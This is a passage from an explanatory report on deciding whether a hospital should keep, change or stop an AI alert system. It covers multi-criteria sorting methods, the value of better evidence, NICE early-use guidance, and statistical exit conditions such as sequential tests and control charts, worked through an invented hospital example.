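Option B beats C in every row, and A never beats B. But someone who wanted A could set the weight for patients to 0.45 and the workload veto to 14 points together. A would then have support of 0.63 against B, with no veto triggered, and B would have only 0.55 against A. Neither change is extreme, so although the committee has good grounds for rejecting C, it has much weaker grounds for preferring B to A.

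Analysts can look for such combinations by drawing all the settings at random from defensible ranges, thousands of times, and reporting how often each result occurs. These frequencies still depend on the ranges chosen. *The Financing of Innovative SMEs* (2013) uses one such method, SMAA-TRI, to rate the credit risk of small innovative companies when the weights and thresholds are imprecise.

As with exchange rates, the committee should fix the weights, thresholds and required level in advance and publish them with a reason for each. Nurses who think the workload veto is too lenient can then rerun the comparison with their own figure. With four criteria and three options, this takes a few minutes on paper.

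### Sorting into keep, change and stop

Sorting also avoids cycles and dependence on other options. A committee compares each option with fixed reference levels, called profiles, rather than with the other options, and puts it in a category. In *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) justify sorting on the grounds that the best available option may still not be good enough, which matters when deciding whether to keep a system in use.

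In the noncompensatory sorting model, the committee decides which levels are satisfactory on each criterion and which combinations of satisfactory criteria are sufficient. Adding a satisfactory criterion to a sufficient combination can't make it insufficient. An option goes into the better category if the criteria it satisfies form a sufficient combination. If an option must satisfy every criterion, the model becomes the conjunctive rule that the hospital used for its ceilings.

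With three categories, the hospital needs two profiles:

| | Keep | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recognised early | At least 340 | At least 280 |
| Staff hours | At most 300 | At most 600 |
| Workload score | At most 55 | At most 65 |
| Detection gap | At most 6 | At most 10 |

Suppose a combination of criteria is sufficient if its weights add up to at least 0.7. An option must then find enough patients and be satisfactory on at least two of the other three criteria. An option that fails this test for both profiles goes into the "stop" category.

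Option B meets every level in the "keep" column. Option A meets the levels for patients and gap, which give it only 0.6, so it goes into "change", where it meets all four levels. Option C also goes into "change", so the hospital would have to improve nurse scoring before relying on it as a fallback. If the AI system's performance drifted and Option A found only 270 patients next year, it would fall into "stop". The hospital could work this out without new figures for B or C.

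The model is noncompensatory because improvement beyond a satisfactory level does not count. Option A would stay in "change" even if it found 500 patients. To move up, it would have to bring its hours or its workload down to the required level.

ELECTRE TRI, the sorting method of the ELECTRE family, is closely related. It tests whether an option outranks a profile, with optional indifference thresholds and vetoes. Its pessimistic and optimistic versions can give different results. The pessimistic version places an option in a category only if the option outranks the profile, while the optimistic version does so unless the profile is strictly better. Option A has support of 0.6 against the "keep" profile, and the profile has support of 0.4 against A. Both are below the required level of 0.7, so A and the profile are incomparable. The pessimistic version therefore puts A in "change" and the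 optimistic version puts it in "keep". The pessimistic version seems better for a burdensome system, since it requires positive evidence that the system is good enough.

Committees don't need weights to use the noncompensatory model. Ersek Uyanık recommends asking people to sort examples instead. A member might hear about a system that finds enough patients within the permitted hours but has too heavy a workload and too wide a gap, and say whether the hospital should keep it. Some sensible rules can't be written with weights. Suppose a member would accept a system that is satisfactory on both patients and gap, or on both hours and workload, but on no other pair. Each accepted pair's weights must reach the required level, and the two pairs cover all four criteria, so the four weights must add up to at least twice that level. But the member rejects patients with hours, and gap with workload,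 so each of those pairs must fall below the required level, and the same four weights must add up to less than twice that level.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of criteria. Four criteria allow 168 possible sets of sufficient combinations, and seven allow more than 2.4 trillion. Even with four criteria, seven yes-or-no questions are not always enough to find the right set, because they can distinguish only 128 cases. Ersek Uyanık developed ways to keep the number of questions small, but regards their number and difficulty as the main obstacle to using the method in practice. With four criteria, the committee has at most 16 combinations to judge, and many of the answers follow from others.

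### Multi-criteria analysis of decisions about AI

Outranking is far from standard in practice. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices* describes ELECTRE and its relative PROMETHEE as mainly academic tools and reports that no official composite indicator is known to use them. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* reports that the most widely used multi-criteria methods in health decisions give each option a value, as weighted sums do.

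The closest published case to a continuation decision comes from the logistics company DHL. Tamtam and Tourabi (2026), in *Enhanced ELECTRE III method with interval-valued hesitant fuzzy linguistic sets*, worked with 18 of its staff on four AI initiatives: warehouse routing, delivery optimisation, demand forecasting and inventory rebalancing. Two executives wanted to know which to deploy fully, which to discontinue or postpone, and which to reposition. Teams rated the initiatives in words on eight criteria, including implementation risk, cybersecurity and how easily staff could adapt. Delivery optimisation ranked first and warehouse routing last, and changing all the thresholds by 10% did not alter this order.

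The calculations don't support much confidence in that order. On cybersecurity, where higher is better, warehouse routing scores 0.83 and delivery optimisation scores 0.71. Yet the formula gives only half support to the claim that warehouse routing is at least as good on this criterion, so an initiative loses support for scoring higher. Tamtam and Tourabi also report a strong objection of 0.72 to warehouse routing because demand forecasting scores 0.86 for cybersecurity. The two scores differ by 0.03, and under their own thresholds a difference below 0.19 should produce no objection.

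The stability test was also easy to pass. No two initiatives differed by more than 0.21 on any criterion, and the lowest veto threshold was 0.55, so no veto could have applied even after the thresholds were cut by 10%. Tamtam and Tourabi also report perfect agreement with a simpler method, but they assumed that method would give the same ranking instead of calculating it.

Their way of handling disagreement would also be risky in a hospital. Four experts ranked the initiatives so differently that the measure of consensus was zero. Tamtam and Tourabi then gave less weight to the experts who were furthest from the middle, and the sustainability expert lost the most. If a hospital did this and only the nurses objected to a system, because only they bore its burden, their view would count for less.

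Other applications concern choosing or adopting a system. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) used five methods, including PROMETHEE, to rank ten AI diagnostic models on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost, but the four hospital scenarios were simulated. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) covers a system's whole life up to decommissioning. Its users exclude options that violate minimum standards for values such as dignity and privacy before weighing anything else, which is the order recommended here. Its healthcare example is hypothetical. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes multi-criteria analysis as particularly suitable for radiology AI still in development, when developers can compare possible designs.

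*Validating an AHP-based decision-support framework for AI adoption in public administration* (Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica, 2026) assessed how ready three real public organisations and five invented ones were to adopt AI. Several methods ranked the eight organisations in much the same order, but they all used the same weights, so their agreement doesn't show that the weights were right.

Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (*HugSelect*, 2026) built a tool that helps developers choose among 71,274 AI models. They used a weighted sum because it is transparent, quick to compute and requires little from the user. These advantages matter more with that many options than with three. In 44 scenarios from published research, the tool's top ten suggestions included 61% of the models the researchers had used, about the same share as commercial chatbots did. This test measures agreement with the researchers'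 choices, which may not have been the best. The user study had only ten participants.

None of these projects checked how a decision turned out after an organisation used multi-criteria analysis to keep or stop a system. A hospital can run a small test of its profiles on systems it reviewed in the past, using only the figures it had at the time. If the hospital would have kept a system under these profiles that staff later abandoned, the committee should find out which criterion was missing before it sorts the next system.

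## Deciding while the evidence is uncertain

The figures in the hospital's table are estimates, though every comparison so far has treated them as exact. One of the least certain is the 50 extra patients whom staff recognise early under Option B compared with Option C. Suppose the hospital's analysts give this gain a 95% interval of 5 to 95, roughly what chance alone would produce with one year of data on each option. Option B also brings 500 more false alarms. If the hospital accepts up to 40 false alarms for each extra patient recognised early, Option B has to find at least 12.5 more patients to break even. The estimate of 50 is far above that figure, but the interval extends below it.

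### Uncertain effects and disputed values

Two committee members can disagree about Option B because they expect different gains, or because they would accept different numbers of false alarms per patient. Research can help only with the expected gain. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2021) defines separate measures of how incomplete people's beliefs and tastes are, and proposes ways to elicit each that give people a reason to answer honestly. A committee can separate the two sources of disagreement more roughly by holding the evidence fixed and varying the acceptable number of false alarms per patient. The chances below are calculated by treating the true gain as normally distributed around 50, with a standard deviation of 45 ÷ 1.96, or about 23.

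| False alarms accepted per patient | Break-even gain | Chance that B is worthwhile | Interval of 5 to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.5% | All below break-even |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | On both sides |
| 15 | 33 | 77% | On both sides |
| 40 | 12.5 | 95% | On both sides |
| 100 | 5 | 97.5% | All at or above break-even |

A nurse whose rate is 5 and a patient's relative whose rate is 100 can both decide now, and they will decide differently. Another study would probably not change either person's mind, so commissioning one would only postpone the negotiation between them. A study would be most useful to a member whose rate is 10, because on the current evidence that person's decision has an even chance of being wrong.

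### Standards of proof

Many health economists choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, however wide the interval around the estimate. Claxton (1999) defended this standard in *The irrelevance of inference*, arguing that the usual cutoffs for statistical significance are arbitrary and that people who wait for significance give up expected benefits. On this view, uncertainty matters to the separate decision of whether to collect more evidence. The hospital would choose Option B and then ask whether a study was worth its cost.

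A stricter standard requires the whole interval to lie above the break-even figure. Option B fails this test because the lower end of its interval, 5, is below the break-even figure of 12.5. This is consistent with its 95% chance of being worthwhile, because a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so an option passes only if that chance is at least 97.5%. For errors of equal size, a hospital that insists on 97.5% treats mistakenly keeping Option B as 39 times as bad as mistakenly stopping it. By stopping Option B, the hospital would also give up an expected benefit of 37.5 patients a year, after allowing for the false alarms.

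There are better reasons than habit to be strict about the evidence. The interval accounts for chance but not bias, and the hospital's figure for Option C depends on how well nurses would score patients today, which nobody has observed. Suppliers also tend to promote their best results. A sceptic might have expected no gain before seeing the data, and might give that expectation as much weight as the data. Combining the two gives an estimate of 25 patients and lowers the chance that Option B is worthwhile to 78%.

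But the sceptic's calculation also suggests a more direct remedy than the strict test. If the hospital suspects bias, it can lower the estimate or widen the interval, and if it thinks a burden on nurses matters more than the rate of 40 implies, it can change the rate. Demanding 97.5% allows for all of these concerns at once but doesn't show how much it allows for each. The strict test's one practical advantage is that an enthusiastic manager will find it harder to argue around.

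People can also disagree about which outcome needs to be proved. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* on the colonoscopy software, the manufacturer Medtronic argues that its GI Genius system "clearly meets" the threshold for a full recommendation, and points out that NICE had recommended AI for stroke for routine use. NICE accepted that GI Genius helps doctors find adenomas in more colonoscopies, but made its approval conditional because it is unclear whether the software helps them find more large adenomas. A more precise estimate of the adenoma detection rate wouldn't have settled this disagreement.

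### What better evidence would be worth

Before paying for a study, the hospital can calculate the most that any study could be worth. Suppose it could learn the true gain exactly. There is about a 95% chance that it would find Option B worthwhile and choose B, as it would have done anyway. In the other 5% of cases, it would switch to Option C and avoid an average loss of just under 10 patients. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth about 0.05 × 10, or half a patient per 10,000 admissions.

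Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. For a normal distribution, the exact formula is

$$\text{EVPI} = \sigma\left[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\right], \qquad z = \frac{|m - t|}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ is the estimate, $t$ is the break-even figure and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve below it. Here $z$ is 37.5 ÷ 23, or about 1.63, and the result is 0.49.

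At the £500 per early recognition assumed earlier, recognising half a patient early is worth about £250 a year, enough to pay for roughly eight hours of staff time. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some uncertainty, so the hospital would find it hard to justify a costly study of this one figure. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives the general rule that it isn't worth investing in information that costs more than its expected value.

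The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though.

| Change | Value of perfect knowledge (patients a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Sceptical starting view, as above | 2.1 |
| Choice between A and B, with the same standard deviation | 2.9 |
| Extra data entry raises the break-even figure to 62.5 | 4.2 |
| Interval twice as wide | 5.4 |

Doubling the width of the interval makes knowledge roughly eleven times as valuable, because a wrong choice becomes more likely and more serious. If the hospital has ignored a serious source of bias, the estimate of half a patient is much too low. The choice between A and B is closer than that between B and C, so testing different alert cutoffs would be more useful to the hospital than testing whether to have alerts at all.

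Evidence is also worth more when hospitals share it. If 200 similar hospitals could use the same result for five years, perfect knowledge would be worth about 500 patients, or £250,000.

Information is worth something only if it could change the choice. The calculation leaves out the hospital's ceilings, under which only Option B is eligible. If the ceilings stay in force, no finding about early recognitions could lead the hospital to choose A or C, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision. A study of the detection gap might be worth more. Option C exceeds the ceiling on that gap by one point, and each measured gap had a margin of error of roughly ten points, so better data could easily make C eligible.

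### The burden of proof when neither option wins

These calculations assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Often they don't, because one analyst expects nurses to have lost much of their skill at scoring patients and another expects them to recover it in a week. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, develops a theory for such cases, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Instead of one probability distribution, the decision maker has a set $\Pi$ of admissible ones. Option $X$ is better than option $Y$ only if its expected value is higher under all of them:

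$$E_\pi[X] > E_\pi[Y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

This is another case of incomplete preferences, but here the cause is uncertainty about effects rather than a range of exchange rates. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports experimental evidence that people's preferences can be incomplete in this way. Bewley adds an inertia rule for choices between options that a person's preferences don't rank. The person stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every admissible probability distribution.

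Suppose the hospital's analysts can defend any expected gain from 5 to 95 patients. After deducting 12.5 for the false alarms, Option B is between 7.5 patients worse and 82.5 patients better than Option C. Neither option beats the other under every admissible distribution, so the inertia rule's answer depends on which option is already in place when the hospital decides.

| Time of the decision | Status quo | Proposal | Result |
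|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | C, nurses score | Install B | Rejected, because the gain might be only 5 |
| Three years later | B, AI alerts | Return to C | Rejected, because the gain might be 95 |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the rule leads the hospital to reject the AI system before adoption and keep it afterwards, even if the hospital installed it after a free trial that nobody evaluated.

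Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. A person could just as rationally choose an option that is incomparable with the status quo. Bewley adds the assumption because it helps explain a good deal of economic behaviour and prevents people from being exploited through money pumps. Both reasons apply to an individual looking after their own interests, and they carry less weight when a hospital decides on behalf of nurses and patients.

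The hospital could reverse the default and keep a running system only if each review shows that it is worth keeping. The foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the report of a commission set up by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, makes the general point that any technology, including AI, "has to prove its worth". There are two good arguments for reversing the default. The supplier and the managers who bought the system are best placed to produce evidence, but they have little reason to do so if the system stays in use when the evidence is uncertain. Also, the longer the system runs, the less people tend to know about how well nurses would manage without it, so the admissible range widens and it becomes harder to show that the fallback is better.

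However, going back also has uncertain effects. Nurses would need retraining, patients could come to harm during the switch, and a hospital that changed course with each year's figures would face these problems repeatedly. A reversed default could also lead the hospital to remove a system that is probably good merely because the evidence is thin. With the figures above, the expected loss would be 37.5 patients a year.

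The default should probably depend on how the system came into use. If Option B once met the hospital's standard of proof against nurse scoring, people who want to remove it should have to show what has changed. If it was introduced as a pilot, they shouldn't have to, however long it has been running. *Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa, 2019) describes a form of inertia that depends on evidence in a similar way, in which the decision maker keeps the current choice only as long as the theory that it is best beats every alternative theory, given a database of cases. The default also has to be acceptable in itself, so the hospital would have to bring nurse scoring within the limit on the detection gap before making it the default.

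### Interval dominance

A more demanding comparison is interval dominance, under which one option beats another only if its lowest admissible value is above the other's highest:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} E_\pi[X] > \max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_\pi[Y]$$

Bewley uses a similar condition for bets. Two people will bet on an event only if the lowest probability one of them gives it is above the highest the other gives it.

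An option that passes the interval dominance test also passes Bewley's, but the reverse doesn't hold, because interval dominance doesn't account for factors that affect both options together. Suppose nobody knows how many patients will deteriorate next year, so Option C's net score could be anywhere from 240 to 330 patients, but Option B scores at least 10 more than C however many do. Interval dominance rules out neither option, because B's lowest score, 250, is below C's highest. Bewley's test selects B, because B scores higher than C in every case.

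Interval dominance is therefore more useful for discarding options than for choosing one. It suits cases where the figures for each option come from separate studies and nobody knows how the errors are related. If an older alert system could score at most 230, the hospital could drop it without further modelling.

The hospital could also do without a default by ranking options by their lowest admissible expected value, a rule that Bewley credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler. In this example the hospital would choose B, whose lowest value is 250, compared with 240 for the alternative. The drawback is that values above the minimum don't affect the ranking, so an option with a range of 251 to 252 would beat B however high B's range extended.

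### Keeping an option open

Some decisions also remove choices that the organisation might want later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for land development, where a cleared forest can't be restored if it turns out to have been valuable. A hospital does the equivalent when it lets its fallback for the AI system disappear.

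Suppose the evidence is weaker than it is for Option B. A system has an 80% chance of being worth 60 patients a year more than nurse scoring and a 20% chance of being worth 40 fewer, and a trial will reveal which is true in a year's time. By ending nurses' training in scoring now, the hospital would save the equivalent of 4 patients, but it could never go back. Counting that saving and one year of use after the trial, the choices compare as follows:

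$$\text{End training: } 0.8 \times 60 - 0.2 \times 40 + 4 = 44$$

$$\text{Keep training: } 0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 0 = 48$$

The second sum contains a zero because the hospital would return to nurse scoring if the trial went badly. Without a trial, it would go on using the system, which has an expected value of 40, and ending the training would be better. Being able to act on the trial's result is worth 8 patients (48 minus 40), which is more than the training's burden of 4. Economists call those 8 patients the quasi-option value. An analyst who replaced the two possible outcomes with their average would miss it, an error that Fisher and Hanemann describe as common in cost-benefit analysis.

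An irreversible choice can still be the right one. If the chance that the system is good were 95%, being able to go back would be worth only 2 patients, and the hospital should end the training. For Option B, being able to return to nurse scoring after learning the true gain is worth half a patient a year, the same as perfect knowledge. The hospital may still want to keep its nurses in practice, but mostly because software fails and performance drifts.

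OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that the argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more in the meantime. The OECD also warns, using climate policy as its example, that waiting can itself do irreversible damage. A hospital that pauses a useful alert system until the evidence improves may lose patients whose condition staff would have recognised in time with the alerts. Experienced nurses may leave if the hospital keeps a burdensome system running.

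Learning can also depend on use, which Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning. Their example is offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site is worth developing. The case for going ahead on some scale is stronger when there is no other way to get the information. A hospital learns most of what it needs to know about an alert system and its fallback by using each on real wards. This is a reason to run both somewhere, though a few wards may be enough.

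### Continuing only as a study

An organisation can also keep a system on condition that it collects the missing evidence. NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out how this works for new technologies. A committee considers whether a technology has "plausible potential" to meet a need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. It then reaches one of three conclusions:

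- The NHS can use the technology and pay for it from core funding while the evidence is collected.
- The technology needs more research, and only the company, research budgets or other non-core funds can pay for its use.
- The NHS should not use it.

The committee needs greater confidence in a technology's value if early use involves large costs that the NHS couldn't recover after a change of mind. It also has to consider whether a recommendation would disrupt studies already under way. The missing evidence should normally be obtainable within three years, although the colonoscopy systems got four years.

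This route is now the usual one for digital tools. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues count 236 technologies in 33 evaluations, 28 of which used the early-use process. In 15 of the 27 published evaluations, the essential missing evidence included data on effectiveness compared with standard care or over a long enough period.

The process looks more lenient when counted by assessment than by technology. Wong and McArthur found in *Learning While Using* that 11 of the 12 early assessments published between June 2025 and June 2026 allowed the NHS to use at least one technology. But those assessments covered 89 technologies, and only 41 were allowed. The decision can also differ between uses of the same technology. During the four years, the NHS may use GI Genius to help doctors detect polyps, but may use its function for judging whether a polyp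 is potentially cancerous only in research.

CaRi-Heart, a tool that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack, went through the whole research-only route. In its 2023 *Recommendations*, NICE acknowledged that the tool predicted risk better than a model based on traditional risk factors. But NICE restricted it to research because the company hadn't set an NHS price and the cost of using the tool while collecting evidence could have been substantial. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) concluded that new evidence could change this advice, and ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026) reports that NICE recommended the tool in December 2026. Useful evidence can evidently accumulate without general use, but patients outside the research had to wait more than three years for the tool.

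NICE's latest early-use draft guidance, published in October 2026, would let the NHS use five AI tools that mark possible cancers on prostate scans, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, urologist Prabhakar Rajan wants the new evidence to show whether the tools reduce unnecessary biopsies and the diagnosis of harmless tumours. A study that measured only detection would miss both of these burdens on patients.

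Regulation may move in the same direction. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the commission's proposal for authorising new AI models in stages, similar to a learner driver's L-plates, with close supervision until a model has proved safe in real use. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

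The invented hospital could continue Option B on similar terms by randomly assigning wards to AI alerts or nurse scoring for fixed periods, with a second check for the patients that scoring tends to miss. It should decide beforehand what gain would justify keeping the system, who pays for the measurements, when permission to use the system expires, and how to allow for checking the results more than once. If the true gain is 50 patients, the hospital would need about three times its present data for an 80% chance of passing the strict test. One hospital can hardly justify that for half a patient a year, so it should look for other hospitals to share the study. If its managers would keep Option B whatever the study found, they should not ask nurses to fill in the extra forms.

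## Setting exit conditions and acting on them

If the hospital keeps Option B, it should decide at the same time which results would make it stop. US and EU rules require some organisations to stop or suspend use of an AI system in certain circumstances, but the hospital has to set its own exit conditions for burden and lost benefit.

### Writing an exit condition

An exit condition, like a limit, has to be specific enough that people can't dispute whether it has been met. It has six parts, and the hospital might write these three conditions:

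| | Lost benefit | Rising burden | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Patients recognised early beyond what nurse scoring would find | False alarms | Share of patients whose data reach the software |
| Level | Below 12.5 per 10,000 admissions | Above 130 | Below 95% |
| Period | All data since the last decision, reviewed yearly | Each month | Any hour |
| Data source | Wards that use nurse scoring for comparison | Alert log | Automatic check |
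| Person with authority | Medical director | Chief nurse | Senior nurse on duty |
| Response | Withdraw | Find the cause within two weeks, or restrict use to the least affected wards | Pause, and score patients by hand |

Option B breaks even at 12.5 extra patients found if it causes 500 extra false alarms and each extra patient is worth 40 of them. If the extra false alarms doubled to 1,000, it would have to find 25 extra patients. The hospital should therefore write the level as "extra false alarms divided by 40", so that it changes with the number of false alarms.

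The measure also has to specify which patients it covers. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) describes a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In a typical month of the first year, 19 patients had to be flagged to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136 because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original patients it was 22. If the hospital had set an exit condition of 50 for all patients, it would have withdrawn the model even though its performance on the original group had hardly changed. The hospital could instead have gone back to using the model only on that group.

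The person with authority to act on an exit condition also needs the means to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people. It points out that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise they carry the responsibility without being able to prevent harm. A senior nurse on a night shift must therefore be able to switch a ward to manual scoring without first reaching the supplier. Withdrawing the system can wait for the medical director, provided the director did not buy it.

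An exit condition should also specify what happens when nobody knows whether it has been met. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes such a rule at OpenAI. Automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or evaluation. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work immediately. The hospital could similarly let permission to use Option B expire if the comparison wards have produced no usable figure by the review date, so that managers gain nothing by failing to collect unfavorable data.

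### Why repeated checks need stricter limits

Suppose the hospital tests each month's data separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false trigger when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

To keep the yearly chance of a false trigger at 5%, the hospital has to limit the chance in each monthly test to about 0.43%. This raises the shortfall needed to trigger the condition from 1.64 standard errors to 2.63, so a real decline has to be larger before anyone acts on it.

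Comparing each month's estimate with 12.5 without a statistical test would be far worse. With a full year of data on each option, the estimated gain of 50 patients had a standard deviation of about 23. A single month's estimate, scaled to a year, has a standard deviation $\sqrt{12}$ times as large, or about 80. Even if the true gain stayed at 50, about 32% of monthly estimates would fall below 12.5, and the chance of at least one such month in a year would be 99%.

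Adding each month's data to the earlier months' reduces the noise, but testing the combined data every month still raises the chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that ten tests, each at the 5% level, give a false positive about 19% of the time.

### Sequential tests and control charts

A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. In the best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the analyst keeps a running total of how much better the data fit a failed system than a sound one. If a failed system has a gain of 12.5 and a sound one has a gain of 50, the total after month $t$ is

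$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + \frac{37.5\,(31.25 - x_t)}{s^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the month's estimated gain, $s$ is its standard deviation of 80, and 31.25 is halfway between the two gains. A month with a lower estimate than 31.25 raises the total, and a month with a higher one reduces it. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of withdrawing a sound system and a 10% chance of keeping a failed one. It then withdraws Option B if the total rises above 2.89, and confirms it and starts again from zero if the total falls below −2.25.

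On average, this takes about 21 months if the gain has fallen to 12.5 and about 18 months if it is still 50. A single test at the end of a fixed period would need about 39 months of data for the same error rates. But these figures assume 833 admissions a month under each option, and the hospital has only 833 in total. If it split its wards evenly between Option B and nurse scoring, an answer would take about three years or more. The gain in early recognitions justifies the system, but it changes too slowly and noisily to be useful for detecting a sudden failure, so warnings have to come from events that happen more often.

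False alarms are a good candidate. Option B produces about 100 a month, and if they are independent, chance alone gives the monthly count a standard deviation of about 10. A control chart plots the count each month with limits three standard deviations above and below the average, here 70 and 130. A system that is working normally has about a 1.6% chance of exceeding 130 at least once in a year. Real alerts cluster, because one very sick patient can set off several, so the hospital should base the limits on how much its own counts have varied. It should also investigate counts below 70, because they may mean the software has stopped receiving data.

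A count above 130 probably means that something has changed, but it isn't enough reason to drop Option B. With a gain of 50 patients, the hospital would accept 2,000 more false alarms a year than under nurse scoring, for a total of 2,700 a year, or 225 a month. The response in the table therefore begins with finding the cause.

Control charts are slow to pick up small, lasting changes. If the average rose from 100 to 110, it would take nearly four years on average for a month to exceed 130. A cumulative sum chart is quicker:

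$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 105)$$

Here $x_t$ is the month's count of false alarms, and the hospital acts when $S_t$ exceeds 50. Counts of 112, 109 and 115 would take the sum from 0 to 7, then 11, then 21. None of those counts looks alarming alone. Using the sum, the hospital would detect a rise to 110 in about ten months on average, with no more false triggers than with the ordinary chart.

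### When staff act on the warnings

An accurate model can appear to fail because staff prevent what it predicts. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts are for patients who would have a cardiac arrest or another emergency if nobody acted, and staff prevent 20 of these emergencies. The records show only the other 10, so the alerts seem to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%. If staff improve and prevent 25, the apparent figure falls to 5%. A hospital with an exit condition based on that figure could withdraw a system that was helping staff prevent emergencies. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh describe this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). A model retrained on these records would also learn that the patients staff saved had been at low risk.

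The bias can also run the other way. An alert may lead a doctor to move a patient to intensive care as a precaution. If the hospital counts every such transfer as a true alarm, some alerts will count as true only because they prompted the transfer.

At Vanderbilt, staff also monitored a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps* reports that in the last year of monitoring, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. This could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

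There are several ways to measure performance that don't depend so heavily on what staff did next.

- Clinicians can review a random sample of records up to the time of the alert, without knowing whether there was one, and judge whether the patient was already deteriorating. The sample has to include patients without alerts, or the hospital will never find the ones the system missed.
- The hospital can compare emergencies per 1,000 admissions on wards with and without the system. This measures the benefit directly, but needs a lot of data.
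- The software can keep calculating risks without showing them to anyone. Under Option B it still scores the patients who would have triggered an alert under Option A, so the hospital can log these hidden alerts and find out what happened to the patients. It would learn at little cost what the higher cutoff misses.

The hospital's measure of patients recognised early avoids part of the problem, because it counts patients whose deterioration staff noticed in time, rather than emergencies. Somebody still has to judge which patients were deteriorating, and can use the sampled records to do so. Staff complaints should also be a data source. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that users may notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects it, or find that it is no longer useful even though its accuracy is unchanged.

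### Different levels for stopping and restarting

If the hospital stopped Option B whenever the gain fell below 12.5 and restarted it whenever the gain rose above 12.5, it could switch back and forth every year. Each switch has costs. Suppose stopping requires an hour of retraining for each of the 200 nurses. Those 200 hours equal the time taken by 1,200 false alarms, which at the hospital's rate is equivalent to 30 patients. Suppose also that restarting the system costs the equivalent of 10 patients, and that the hospital expects any change in the gain to last five years. It should then stop only if

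$$5 \times (12.5 - g) > 30$$

where $g$ is the yearly gain, which means stopping below 6.5. By the same reasoning, it should restart only if $5 \times (g - 12.5) > 10$, or above 14.5. Between these levels, the hospital does better to leave things as they are, whichever option is running.

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), Avinash Dixit considered a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave. He showed that uncertainty widens the gap between the price at which the firm enters and the lower price at which it leaves, and that the gap can be wide even when the entry and exit costs are small. The firm stays through some losses because prices may recover, and it stays out despite some prospect of profit because prices may fall.

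The same thing happens in the hospital. Suppose the gain has fallen to 5. If it were certain to stay there for five years, keeping the system would lose 7.5 patients a year, or 37.5 in total, so stopping at a cost of 30 would be better. But suppose that after one year the gain will either recover to 25 or drop to −15, with equal probability, and stay there for the other four. If the hospital waits, it loses 7.5 patients in the first year. It then either gains 50 over the next four years or stops at a cost of 30:

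$$-7.5 + 0.5 \times 50 - 0.5 \times 30 = 2.5$$

If the hospital stops now and restarts after a recovery, it expects $-30 + 0.5 \times (50 - 10) = -10$. Waiting is better, although the gain is already low enough that the hospital would stop if nothing more could change.

This argument differs from keeping a system because of past spending, since retraining and restarting are future costs. But it gives a system's supporters an incentive to exaggerate how hard leaving would be. It also shouldn't apply to the hospital's limits on workload and unequal detection. The expense of switching doesn't reduce a nurse's excessive workload, so a breach of a limit calls for the exception procedure or an immediate restriction.

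### Lost skill and dependence

How disruptive it would be to stop using the system depends on how well staff can still work without it. The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to expect some loss of skill, though it can't show how much.

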